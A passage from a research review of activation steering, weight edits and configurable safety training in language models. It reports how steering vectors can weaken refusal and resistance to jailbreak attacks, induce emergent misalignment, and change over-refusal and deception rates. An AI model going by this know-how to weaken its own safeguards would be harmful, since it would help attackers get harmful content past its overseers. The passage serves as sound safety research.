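where r sets how large the difference in activity has to be. With r = 0.6, activities of 3 and 1 give 3 − 1.67 = 1.33, so a weight of −0.4 scores 0.53. Activities of 1.5 and 1 give a negative score.

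The researchers then multiply the top 4% of weights in each matrix by 1 + α, with α below zero. At α = −1 this sets the weights to zero, and below −1 it reverses their signs. In four of the five models, the best α was −1.25 or −1.5, which turns a weight of −0.4 into 0.1 or 0.2.

They tested the models on 116 new questions, each with a system prompt ordering a sexist answer. These are averages over the five models, which have between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

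| Method | Answers with sexist content |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57.9% |
| Steering at one layer | 50.9% |
| Fairness prompt | 30.2% |
| Weight edit | 24.3% |
| Weight edit and fairness prompt | 11.9% |

The edit's advantage over the fairness prompt is modest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.2 points), and only one model showed a clear difference on its own. In a small check, human raters found more sexism in the edited models' answers than the automated judge did. They put the rate at 38%, compared with 48% for the fairness prompt and 53% for the unmodified models.

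Combining the edit with the prompt was more useful than using either alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combination failed on six questions, compared with 38 for the edit alone and 44 for the prompt alone. Only 19 questions failed under both the edit alone and the prompt alone.

The edited models usually ignored the order and answered fairly instead of refusing, which would suit a game better. But they also followed fewer harmless orders about style, such as speaking like a pirate. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of following these fell from 95.8% to 79.2% after the edit, and Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 87.5% to 66.7%. These figures are rough because there were only 24 style prompts, but a studio that gives every character its own way of speaking should check for this problem.

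The sexism edit also made the Llama model more likely to answer honestly when ordered to deceive the user about facts. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that its rate of honest answers rose from 37.9% to 74.7% on one benchmark and from 27.8% to 76.3% on another, although none of the prompts used to make the edit concerned lying. They conclude that the edit partly weakens a general mechanism for following orders to produce content the model would otherwise avoid.

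### Testing an edit for category specificity

No study has shown that any of these edits acts on a single harm category. Abu Shairah and colleagues, *Steer2Edit*, SPECTRA and LLM-VA all treat harmful requests as one group. Instructed sexism comes closest to a harm category, but the sexism edit also changed how the model responded to orders to lie.

A proper test could follow Perin and colleagues' experiments on traits. After subtracting the edit for each trait, they measured all three traits while prompting the model to show them. The last column gives the average fall in the other two traits divided by the fall in the target trait, so 0 would mean a perfectly specific edit.

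| Model and edit | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | |
| Evil edit | 0.5 | 93.8 | 71.3 | 0.13 |
| Hallucination edit | 26.2 | 1.9 | 50.6 | 0.58 |
| Sycophancy edit | 63.3 | 89.3 | 14.6 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 | |
| Evil edit | 0.2 | 69.8 | 37.5 | 0.27 |
| Hallucination edit | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.80 |
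| Sycophancy edit | 42.7 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 0.40 |

The evil edit in Llama was fairly specific, but the hallucination edit in Qwen suppressed malicious answers as completely as the evil edit did. This may be partly because the hallucination edits covered more layers than the others in both models. Harm categories would probably be harder to separate than these traits. By the same measure, the hate edit that *C-ΔΘ* tested in Llama-3.1-8B had a spillover of 2.3, meaning it raised refusal in the other categories more than twice as much as for hate.

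That last figure is partly due to the starting rates, since refusal of hateful requests was already high and had less room to rise than refusal of health advice. A fair test would choose prompts so that the unmodified model refuses a similar share in every category, as Joad and colleagues did for harmful and harmless requests. It would also compare edits at strengths that have the same effect on the target category, since a weak edit affects other categories less simply because it has less effect overall. *C-ΔΘ* did this by comparing methods at similar rates of harmful refusal.

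Each category would need harmless prompts that resemble its harmful ones, such as history questions about religious persecution for a hate edit. The test should also include a general edit of the same size, computed from harmful prompts from all categories. If the hate edit affected prompts outside its category as much as the general edit did, computing it from hateful prompts would have made no difference.

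For five categories, the test would compare five edits and the general edit on ten sets of prompts. Computing the edits would be quick, since Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues need less than two minutes to select the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the work would be writing the prompts and judging the answers.

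## What steering does to abilities, harmless requests and resistance to attack

A steering vector that changes refusal by the intended amount can also change other behaviour. Researchers usually check only that a steered model still writes fluently or passes general knowledge tests. Of the 12 methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, only two measured the effect on closely related behaviour, and none measured whether the model had become easier to attack.

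### Fewer wrong refusals and weaker resistance

Steering can greatly reduce over-refusal. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested harmless questions that came with retrieved documents, some of them contaminated with unsafe text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of these questions without steering and 4.3% with it. These figures cover only harmless questions, so they don't show whether steering made the model worse in other ways.

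Goyal and Daumé used three criteria to measure the side effects of steering. General specificity means that the model's fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability stay the same. Control specificity means that the model still refuses plainly worded harmful requests, and robust specificity means that it still refuses adversarially worded ones. To test robust specificity, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known attack prompts, for 2,500 attempts per model.

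They compared five ways of finding a vector that makes a model answer harmless requests that sound dangerous:

- Difference of means subtracts average activations, as in the earlier sections.
- A linear probe is a classifier trained to separate the two groups of activations, and its weights serve as the vector.
- A supervised vector comes from training the vector itself to make helpful answers more likely.
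- ReFT-r1 combines the probe's objective with the supervised one.
- Partial orthogonalisation is the method of Wang, Hu and colleagues, which removes the overlap with true refusal.

The last method protects justified refusals by design. For the other four, the researchers added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of desired behaviour, so that the vector wouldn't push the model towards answering such requests. They chose the α that gave the largest gap, on separate prompts, between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones.

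These Llama-3.1-8B results are calculated from the reported baselines and changes. PHTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, and PHTest also supplied the prompts used to compute the vectors.

| Llama-3.1-8B | PHTest answered | OR-Bench answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 84% | 43% | 55% | 45% | 97% | 55% |
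| Difference of means | 92% | 58% | 48% | 50% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 75% | 55% | 47% | 87% | 25% |
| Supervised vector | 88% | 22% | 47% | 48% | 98% | 36% |
| ReFT-r1 | 89% | 48% | 58% | 51% | 94% | 32% |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 93% | 100% | 54% | 47% | 94% | 30% |

Partial orthogonalisation reduced the share of safe answers under attack from 55% to 30%. An engineer who looked only at the first five columns would miss this drop and probably choose the method, because it eliminated refusals on the OR-Bench prompts, barely changed the ability scores, and lowered safety on plain harmful requests by only three points.

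Resistance to attack fell with every method in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B started at 60% and lost 5 to 18 points, Llama-3.2-3B started at 92% and lost 8 to 15, and Gemma-2-2B started at 60% and lost 10 to 16. The smallest loss, 5 points in Qwen, came from the supervised vector, which badly damaged the model's general ability, cutting its MMLU score from 62% to 33%. Apart from that case, the researchers found no statistically significant loss of general ability.

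Goyal and Daumé added examples of refused harmful requests when building the vectors, to preserve refusal, but they report similar results without those examples.

They explain the loss by where disguised requests lie among the activations. An attack moves a harmful request towards the harmless ones, so a vector that pushes borderline requests towards compliance also pushes the disguised ones. The toy model from earlier, which refuses above a projection of 2.12, illustrates this. Suppose a plain harmful request has a projection of 3.54, a disguised one 2.5 and a wrongly refused harmless one 2.4. Steering with α = −0.5 lowers these to 3.04, 2.0 and 1.9. The model now answers the harmless request, still refuses the plain harmful one, and answers the disguised one. A standard test would show only the first two results.

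The researchers chose every setting using plain harmful requests, so the procedure didn't penalise a loss of resistance to attack. Including disguised requests would be an obvious improvement, but the researchers warn that it might not protect against new attacks. They also compared steering methods only with each other. A system prompt that discouraged over-refusal might weaken resistance too, so the result doesn't show that steering is worse than the alternatives.

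### Vectors for unrelated traits

The game studio might also steer for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as giving a character a personality. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits including openness, sycophancy, hallucination and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They computed each vector from multiple-choice questions by subtracting the activations at the answer that lacked the trait from those at the answer that showed it. They applied the vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

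Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, but it often raised the rate by more than 30 points under two simple attacks. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering and 42% when steered with a vector for a kind of self-awareness. A simple attack on the steered model succeeded 80% of the time.

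Some of the effects make intuitive sense. Sycophancy and openness generally made models easier to attack, perhaps because both involve going along with the user. But the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack, as did one for coordinating with other AI systems. Li and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in the geometry of the vectors. For each vector v they calculated how fast the attack success rate A rises with steering strength,

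s = (A(1.5) − A(−1.5)) / 3

and fitted a straight line relating s to the cosine between v and the model's refusal direction r̂:

s = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂)

A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing towards refusal make the model safer and those pointing away make it less safe. The table gives results for one of the attacks. Its last two columns show the average size of the change in attack success, in points, before and after the researchers removed each vector's component along r̂.

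| Model | γ₁ | Variation explained | Change, original vectors | Change, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 | 2% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | −36.5 | 87% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | −82.1 | 87% | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −125.2 | 85% | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −180.7 | 91% | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −193.4 | 88% | 12.7 | 10.2 |

In Qwen2.5-32B, if one vector's cosine with the refusal direction is 0.1 higher than another's, its effect on attack success is about 19 points lower per unit of strength. In Llama-2-7B the difference is less than 4 points.

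The relationship disappears in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. This is weak evidence against the theory, because steering changed attack success on that model by only 1.4 points on average, which left little for the cosine to explain.

Li and colleagues conclude from the steeper lines that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. That may be right, but a cosine ignores a vector's length, and they didn't rescale their vectors to a common length. Longer vectors in the larger models could explain some of the difference in slope. The lines are also fitted to few points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the reported correlation and p-value imply about nine vectors.

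The last column is harder to explain with a simple geometric account. Removing the overlap with r̂ reduced the change by 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, averaged over plain requests and both attacks. The reduction should have been much larger if the overlap caused most of the harm. Li and colleagues attribute this to refusal's other directions and to mixing in later layers, which also limit orthogonalisation. A strongly negative cosine is probably best treated as a warning sign, but subtracting the overlap doesn't make a vector safe.

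A vector's direction relative to refusal also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector points away from refusal, and increasing its strength reduced these over-refusals. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points towards refusal and sharply increased them. Some of the apparent gains in safety therefore come only from the model becoming more cautious.

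### Compliance, JSON and the first few words

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors they had computed from harmless data. One was for general compliance, and the other was for output in JSON, a standard format for structured data that a studio's software might need for each line of dialogue. They assumed that the developer controls the steering and that attackers can only send messages and read replies.

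Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector reduced refusal of everyday requests from 9% to 6% in Llama-2-7B, from 2% to 0% in Llama-3-8B and from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The loss of safety was much larger than some of these gains. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, even though the requests were plainly worded. The benefit was that the model stopped refusing 2% of everyday requests. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%.

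Steering also made automated attacks more effective. One attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The compliance vector raised the success rates of two other attacks by 10 and 14 percentage points, and the JSON vector raised them by 4 and 6. The tests of those two attacks used only 50 requests, so a 4-point increase is two extra successes.

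Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to the first few tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x splits into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

Safety training seems to act largely on the first factor. A model tends to continue an answer the way it began, refusing after an apology and helping after a helpful opening. The compliance vector makes helpful openings more likely, and the JSON vector makes the model open with a bracket instead of the usual apology.

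To test this, the researchers took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured how much steering changed the probability of each token. The change was largest in the first few tokens and levelled off quickly. This shows where steering has the most effect, but not that the early tokens cause the rest. Borah and colleagues provide some causal evidence from the opposite direction. They added a refusal vector for only the first few tokens, and this noticeably increased refusal.

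A small shift at the start can matter a great deal when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, raising each attempt's chance of success from 2% to 10% raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 33% to 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a modest loss on plain requests can become a large one under attack.

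Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. In a two-dimensional map of activations at a late layer, about 60% of harmful prompts crossed into the harmless region when either vector was applied. This evidence is weaker, because the mapping method (t-SNE) distorts distances and the boundary between the regions exists only on the map.

If JSON causes trouble because the answer can't begin with an apology, then asking for JSON in the prompt might cause the same problem. The safety tests compared steered models with unsteered ones that were free to answer in ordinary text, so they can't separate the effect of the format from that of the vector.

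To limit the loss of safety, the researchers computed a compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. In preliminary tests, this vector kept the benefit and reduced safety less. Goyal and Daumé gained little from a similar idea, so an operator shouldn't assume it will work.

There is also evidence that a vector with no obvious connection to refusal can weaken it. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering along random directions compromised safety. A random vector with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular refusal direction, so overlap with that direction can't explain the result.

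### Side effects beyond refusal

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured a wider range of side effects, using a benchmark of 18 datasets on topics including reasoning, factual accuracy, moral judgement, political views and social behaviour such as flattering the user. They applied five steering methods to three small models, and summarised the side effects as the square root of the average squared change across everything they hadn't meant to alter.

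Reasoning was almost unaffected, with average changes below 2% in every case, so a standard test of ability would not have detected the larger changes elsewhere. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10% on average in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models. Individual changes were much larger, with some social behaviours getting worse by as much as 76%. Steering to reduce hallucination moved one model's political answers 28% to the left and another's 25% to the right.

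Part of the damage came from how Siu and colleagues chose the settings. Like Arditi and colleagues, they normally rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions too much. Without that filter, steering was more effective on refusal and hallucination, but the side effects often more than doubled. They tested only lowering refusal, because they expected raising it to make the models refuse everything. Their results therefore don't show how raising refusal affects flattery or moral judgement.

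A more alarming side effect resembles emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, averaged the resulting change in activations, and used it to steer the original models. They found that steering can cause the same problem.

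The steered models gave coherent harmful answers to between 11% and 58% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests mostly unrelated to code. The unmodified models did so for less than 3%. In all six models, steering had a stronger effect than the fine-tuning that produced the vector. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harmful answers resulted from the source of the vector rather than from steering itself. An ordinary refusal direction comes from a different source, but an operator who uses a vector from someone else's fine-tuned model may also introduce behaviours that the vector's description doesn't mention.

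The same experiments show that a low attack success rate can be misleading. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at α = 1 to 37.4% at α = 2.5, then fell to 0% at α = 5 because the model had almost stopped producing usable text. Only 4 of 313 answers at α = 5 were coherent enough to count.

### Coherence over long answers and conversations

Milder damage to the text can build up over a long conversation, such as one with a game character that speaks for hours. Most steering experiments score one short answer, so they may miss it.

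Steering can make even single answers much less coherent and relevant. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored the steered answers at 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompting. They scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages seem to include steering strengths well beyond the useful range, so they probably exaggerate the damage at a sensible setting.

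The results also depended on the behaviour. Steering matched prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general tendency but can't supply the facts that define a particular person. If so, steering should work better for a general tendency, such as refusing more readily, than for a detailed policy with exceptions, such as the publisher's ban on violence except in historical battles.

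Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested steered models over whole conversations in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used system prompts to instruct Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it back towards honesty or compassion. One copy of the model played the steered assistant and another played the user, for 5 turns in the honesty tests and 10 in the compassion tests.

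A fixed vector restored both traits, but it caused the most repetition, within answers and from one turn to the next. In the compassion tests, coherence also declined over the 10 turns. The fixed vector lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at strengths the researchers had chosen to keep single answers coherent.

Two alternatives did better by steering only the tokens that needed it. Both compute each token's projection ρ on the steering direction and leave the token alone if ρ is above a threshold m. Below the threshold, one method moves the projection to a fixed target, and the other moves it by an amount that depends on the distance to the threshold:

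ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 2 and α = 1, a token with a projection of 1 moves to 3, one at 1.9 moves only to 2.1, and one at 2.5 doesn't move. This second method preserved general ability best and added the least repetition. The fixed-target method also kept coherence steady, but it lowered Llama's ability when used to steer for honesty. In that case, many ordinary tokens had projections near or below the threshold, so the method changed text that needed no correction, as a gate does when it fires on arithmetic.

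Herbster and colleagues leave refusal for future work. Their methods might transfer poorly to refusal, because harmless requests should have a low projection on the refusal direction. Raising the projection of every token where it is low would make the model refuse harmless requests, so an operator who wanted to increase refusal would still need a separate test of what the request is about.

### Unreliable effects across inputs

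A vector can also do nothing or have the opposite effect on some prompts, which an average doesn't show. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted these failures by cause. In 30–90% of them, depending on the kind of task, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper takes as a sign that the model didn't represent the concept for that prompt. In another 10–27%, the layer was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no consistent effect. Adjusting α is unlikely to help in the first case, but trying a neighbouring layer may help in the second.

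*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found two warning signs in the examples used to compute a vector, which could help predict failures before deployment. Steering was less reliable when the differences between paired examples' activations pointed in many directions, and when the two groups' activations overlapped along the final vector. Rewording the training prompts changed the vectors' directions but not, by much, how well they worked, so it didn't make steering reliable for behaviours where it had been unreliable.

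Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the two groups were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045). This need not contradict the result above, because distance and overlap are different measures. Two groups whose averages are 2 apart barely overlap if each has a spread of 0.3, while groups 4 apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 5. Bas and Novak also found that vectors computed from more examples could be used at higher strengths, even though the distance between the averages shrank. An operator would probably gain more from collecting more examples than from searching for more extreme ones.

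### Models that reason before answering

The strongest current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so steering can act on the reasoning as well as the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it otherwise always refused, to find out how much its decision depended on the reasoning text.

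When the researchers kept the original reasoning and steered only the final answer, the model complied with about 40% of the requests. Without any reasoning text, it complied with 70%. The original reasoning contained arguments for refusing, and evidently made the model more likely to refuse. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, compliance rose to 94%. With the new reasoning kept and the steering switched off, the model still complied with 48% of the requests.

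The last figure matters for anyone who switches steering on and off, because text written under steering stays in the model's context and influences what it writes next. Some of the effect may therefore remain after a gate stops steering partway through an answer. The first figure suggests that steering only the final answer will have a weaker effect than an operator expects. A strength chosen that way could be far too high once the model's reasoning is steered too.

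These results come from one small model, and Yang and colleagues tested only steering that lowers refusal. Raising refusal probably involves the reasoning in a similar way, but the percentages are not a reliable guide to that case. Yang and colleagues also found that phrase matching recognised 36% of this model's refusals, compared with 84% for a safety classifier.

The experiment on Qwen3-Next-80B described earlier is more encouraging. García-Ferrero and colleagues steered at every step of generation, including the reasoning, and reduced refusal of political questions from 92.35% to 23.82%. The model still responded safely to 99% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. It may have helped that, among the settings that removed enough refusals, they chose the one that least changed the probabilities of 128 answers the model already gave willingly. Steering the same model with other kinds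 of vector reduced its safety more. But the harmful requests were plainly worded, and Goyal and Daumé's steered models also looked safe on plain requests.

### Side effects that make a model safer

Side effects can also help the operator, as they did with some of the trait vectors. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports large improvements from a method that steers during fine-tuning. Engineers add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach the trait, then remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

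Using a hallucination vector lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Coherence stayed steady, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the vector's strength changed. Oddly, hallucination itself changed much less, staying at 70% or above on the researchers' scale.

Much of this improvement probably came from preventing some of the damage done by fine-tuning on the hallucination data, which had badly weakened refusal. With the sycophancy data, Llama's attack success rate was only 8.2% before steering was added, and steering raised it to 11.9%.

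Whether sycophancy steering helped also depended on the benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success ended where it had started on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, and rose from 42% to 59% on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Each result is from a single run, so small changes may be noise, but the 17-point rise is hard to dismiss. Because results differed between benchmarks, Tang and colleagues recommend using several safety benchmarks. They didn't report how often the models refused harmless prompts, so the models that resisted more attacks may also have refused more ordinary requests.

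Steering can also correct a model that already misbehaves. Herbster and colleagues tested a Llama-3.3-70B model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its score on an honesty test had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with a vector computed from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with one of the selective methods and 74.6% with the other.

### Gates, larger models and what remains untested

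Most of the results showing damage come from applying a fixed vector to every request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing group of methods that steer selectively, including CAST and AlphaSteer, and these should limit the damage. If the studio lowers refusal only when a gate detects fictional violence, an attacker has to disguise a request as fictional violence before the steering helps.

Siu and colleagues tested this by adding CAST's gate to their steering methods. For refusal, the gate kept the full effect of unfiltered steering while reducing the side effects to roughly the level of the filtered version. For bias, it worked poorly because the test questions resembled the everyday instructions used to set the gate, so it fired too often. It also didn't prevent one of the worst cases, in which steering Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination made the model more likely to answer harmful requests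 and more openly biased.

A gate can't solve the problem Goyal and Daumé found if the operator wants fewer refusals on requests that attackers imitate, such as requests for violent fiction.

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, so it may not apply to current ones. Goyal and Daumé tested nothing above 8 billion parameters, and Xiong and colleagues used three models from 2023 and 2024. Current models resist attacks better and may remain safe enough even if steering weakens that resistance. But size alone doesn't seem to reduce the effect of steering. In the tests by Li and colleagues, steering changed attack success more in the larger Qwen models than in the smallest, although the larger ones were safer to begin with. The 70- and 80-billion-parameter models did well with more careful methods, so their results can't show whether the size or the method was responsible. Outside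 researchers can't run these tests on the leading closed models.

Nearly all these tests also changed activations rather than weights. A weight edit that writes the same vector into the model would probably have similar side effects. In either case, Xiong and colleagues advise treating the change like a software patch and repeating the safety tests, including automated attacks, whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. For the studio, that means attacking the model in the form its players will use, with the character prompt, output format and any gate in place.

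## How models trained on many safety policies compare

Steering and weight arithmetic adjust a model that its developer trained for a single policy. Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA), Zhang and colleagues' method, instead trains the model once to follow safety configs, which are written descriptions of allowed and disallowed content in the system prompt. Any chat model can be given such a description, so the training is only worthwhile if it makes the model follow the config more closely than prompting alone does.

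### Training on varied configs

The training method, CoSAlign, starts from safe and risky prompts. The researchers sorted the risks into eight categories. Each config allows any subset of these categories and is worded with one of ten templates, which gives 2⁸ × 10 = 2,560 possible configs. The researchers paired each prompt with several configs, generated answers, and gave each answer a small penalty for an allowed risk, a medium one for not addressing the request, and a large one for a disallowed risk. The model then learned from 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

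The penalty for refusing an allowed request is larger than the penalty for writing allowed violence. But every training config allows or forbids whole categories. A game studio that allows fights and blood but not severed limbs allows only part of a category, so it relies on the model to generalise from coarser rules.

### How CoSA-Score works

The right number of refusals depends on the config, so a refusal rate can't measure this kind of control. CoSA-Score instead averages h × s over all the answers, where h is an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and s is 1 if the answer obeys the config and −1 if it doesn't.

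Suppose the studio's model gives three answers. It writes a bloody sword fight well (h = 0.9, s = 1), refuses to write a threat that the studio allows (h = 0, s = 1), and writes a decent battle scene in which a soldier loses an arm (h = 0.6, s = −1). The score is

(0.9 + 0 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.1

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one whose helpful answers violate the config as often as they comply with it. The two rates behind the score help distinguish these cases.

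### The 2024 results

The main test has 3,200 prompts and eight configs. Three configs are "unseen", meaning they are based on categories the researchers kept out of training (weapons, drugs and sexual content). GPT-4o judged the answers. In the table, "allowed" is the share of all answers that were helpful and obeyed the config, and "disallowed" is the share that were helpful but broke it.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Seen: score | Allowed | Disallowed | Unseen: score | Allowed | Disallowed |
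|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Config and five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSAlign, checking its own answers | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Training the model roughly doubled its score compared with prompting it with five examples. Nearly all of the gain came from more helpful answers that followed the config, but the trained model also broke the config almost three times as often as the prompted one.

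CoSA-Score lets one helpful answer cancel out one equally helpful violation, and an operator may not accept that exchange rate. Suppose a violation costs w times what a helpful answer is worth, and all helpful answers count equally. On unseen configs, the trained model then beats prompting with five examples only if

42.8 − 8.0w > 20.2 − 3.0w

which requires w to be below about 4.5. On seen configs the limit is about 6.9. A publisher that would give up ten good stories to avoid one with alcohol in it should, on these figures, have preferred the prompted model. The last row of the table, where the model replaces answers it considers violations with refusals, has a lower CoSA-Score than CoSAlign alone, but it becomes the better choice once w exceeds about 3 on seen configs or 1.6 on unseen ones.

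Zhang and colleagues also built CoSApien, a human-written benchmark with 40 prompts for each of five realistic configs, including the studio's and the publisher's policies. A human annotator judged the answers. The CoSAlign model scored 0.597; 77.0% of its answers were helpful and allowed, and 8.0% were helpful but disallowed. A Llama model with only basic instruction training, given the config and five examples, scored 0.363, and 23.5% of its answers were helpful but disallowed.

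The 8.0% is 16 answers out of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. Violations were a particular problem on mixed requests, where the model should fulfil one part and leave out another. Only 21 of the 200 prompts are mixed, but many of the studio's requests would be.

The training reduced general ability only slightly. Llama's average over four tests fell by 0.9 points, with almost no change on MMLU and a drop of 0.7 points on GSM8K. Its average on four sets of harmful requests stayed at 98.7%.

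Results for GPT-4o were less encouraging. The researchers could only train it to imitate good answers, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't offer the later stage that compares better and worse answers. Its score on seen configs rose from 0.264 to 0.361, but helpful violations rose from 0.8% to 13.3%. Llama showed the same pattern after imitation alone, with 17.2% helpful violations, and the comparison stage reduced that to 5.2%.

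These base models are all from 2024. Current models follow system prompts much more reliably, so special training may now have a considerably smaller advantage over a well-written prompt.

### Configurable models of 2026

*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits the safety policy into two levels. During training, the model learns a global policy that covers critical risks such as child safety and violent extremism. Below that, an operator can define new risk labels in the prompt and assign each an action: comply, guide the user towards something constructive, or reject. The model, PACT, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, first writes out whether the request falls under the global policy, then whether it matches one of the operator's labels, and then acts accordingly.

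With only the global policy active, 95.9% of PACT's answers on public safety benchmarks were safe, compared with 97.6% for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. PACT had the higher CoSA-Score (0.201 against 0.154) because gpt-oss-120b tended to refuse without offering anything useful. Si and colleagues also report that PACT gave the best control over custom policies among the models they compared, in tests using CoSApien and 5,361 requests involving five risk labels absent from PACT's training. They dropped CoSApien's 21 mixed requests because their automatic judges couldn't score them reliably, so the result doesn't cover the studio's hardest cases.

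Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a judge to give answers a graded safety score under a given config. On answers to CoSApien's prompts, it reached an F1 of 0.946, compared with 0.814 for the Llama-3.1-8B model it started from. Part of its training closely resembles the studio's policy. The researchers had a language model list subcategories of each harm, such as severed body parts under violence, rank them by severity, and write guidelines that forbid the worst few and allow the rest.

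They also tested whether changing one category in the config affects only the judge's decisions about that category. Under a strict policy, the judge flagged 84.3% of answers that violated a given category. Deleting that category from the config lowered the rate by only 12.5 points. Replacing it with an explicit permission lowered the rate by 70.8 points, while judgments about other categories shifted by about 4 points. This is much more category-specific than any edit in *C-ΔΘ*, although judging text against a rule is easier than writing text that obeys it. The results also suggest that the studio should explicitly allow blood, since leaving it off the list of forbidden content may not be enough.

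Jiang and colleagues then used the judge to train a separate copy of Mistral-7B for each CoSApien config, so each new policy again needed its own training run. Even with the same judge and written policy, the training method had a large effect on how cautious the model became. Under the studio's config, one method produced a model that scored 0.975 for safety and 3.675 for helpfulness, and another produced a model that scored 0.797 and 4.719.

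The CoSA-Scores from Jiang and colleagues and from PACT can't be compared with each other or with the 0.408 and 0.597 from 2024. Jiang and colleagues report 3.500 and 3.710 for the studio's config because they score helpfulness on a larger scale. In their scores, a violation also seems to count as roughly zero instead of subtracting from the total, since 0.797 × 4.719 = 3.76. PACT's 0.201 comes from benchmarks made up largely of harmful requests, which give a model few chances to be helpful.

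### Learned vectors in place of written rules

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text of a config with learned vectors. For each category, it trains a few vectors that go before the request as if they were tokens, while the model's weights stay fixed. Training pushes the vectors to make the model refuse requests in that category, and a penalty keeps the model's output on other requests close to what it would be without the vectors. To forbid several categories, an operator puts each category's vectors before the request.

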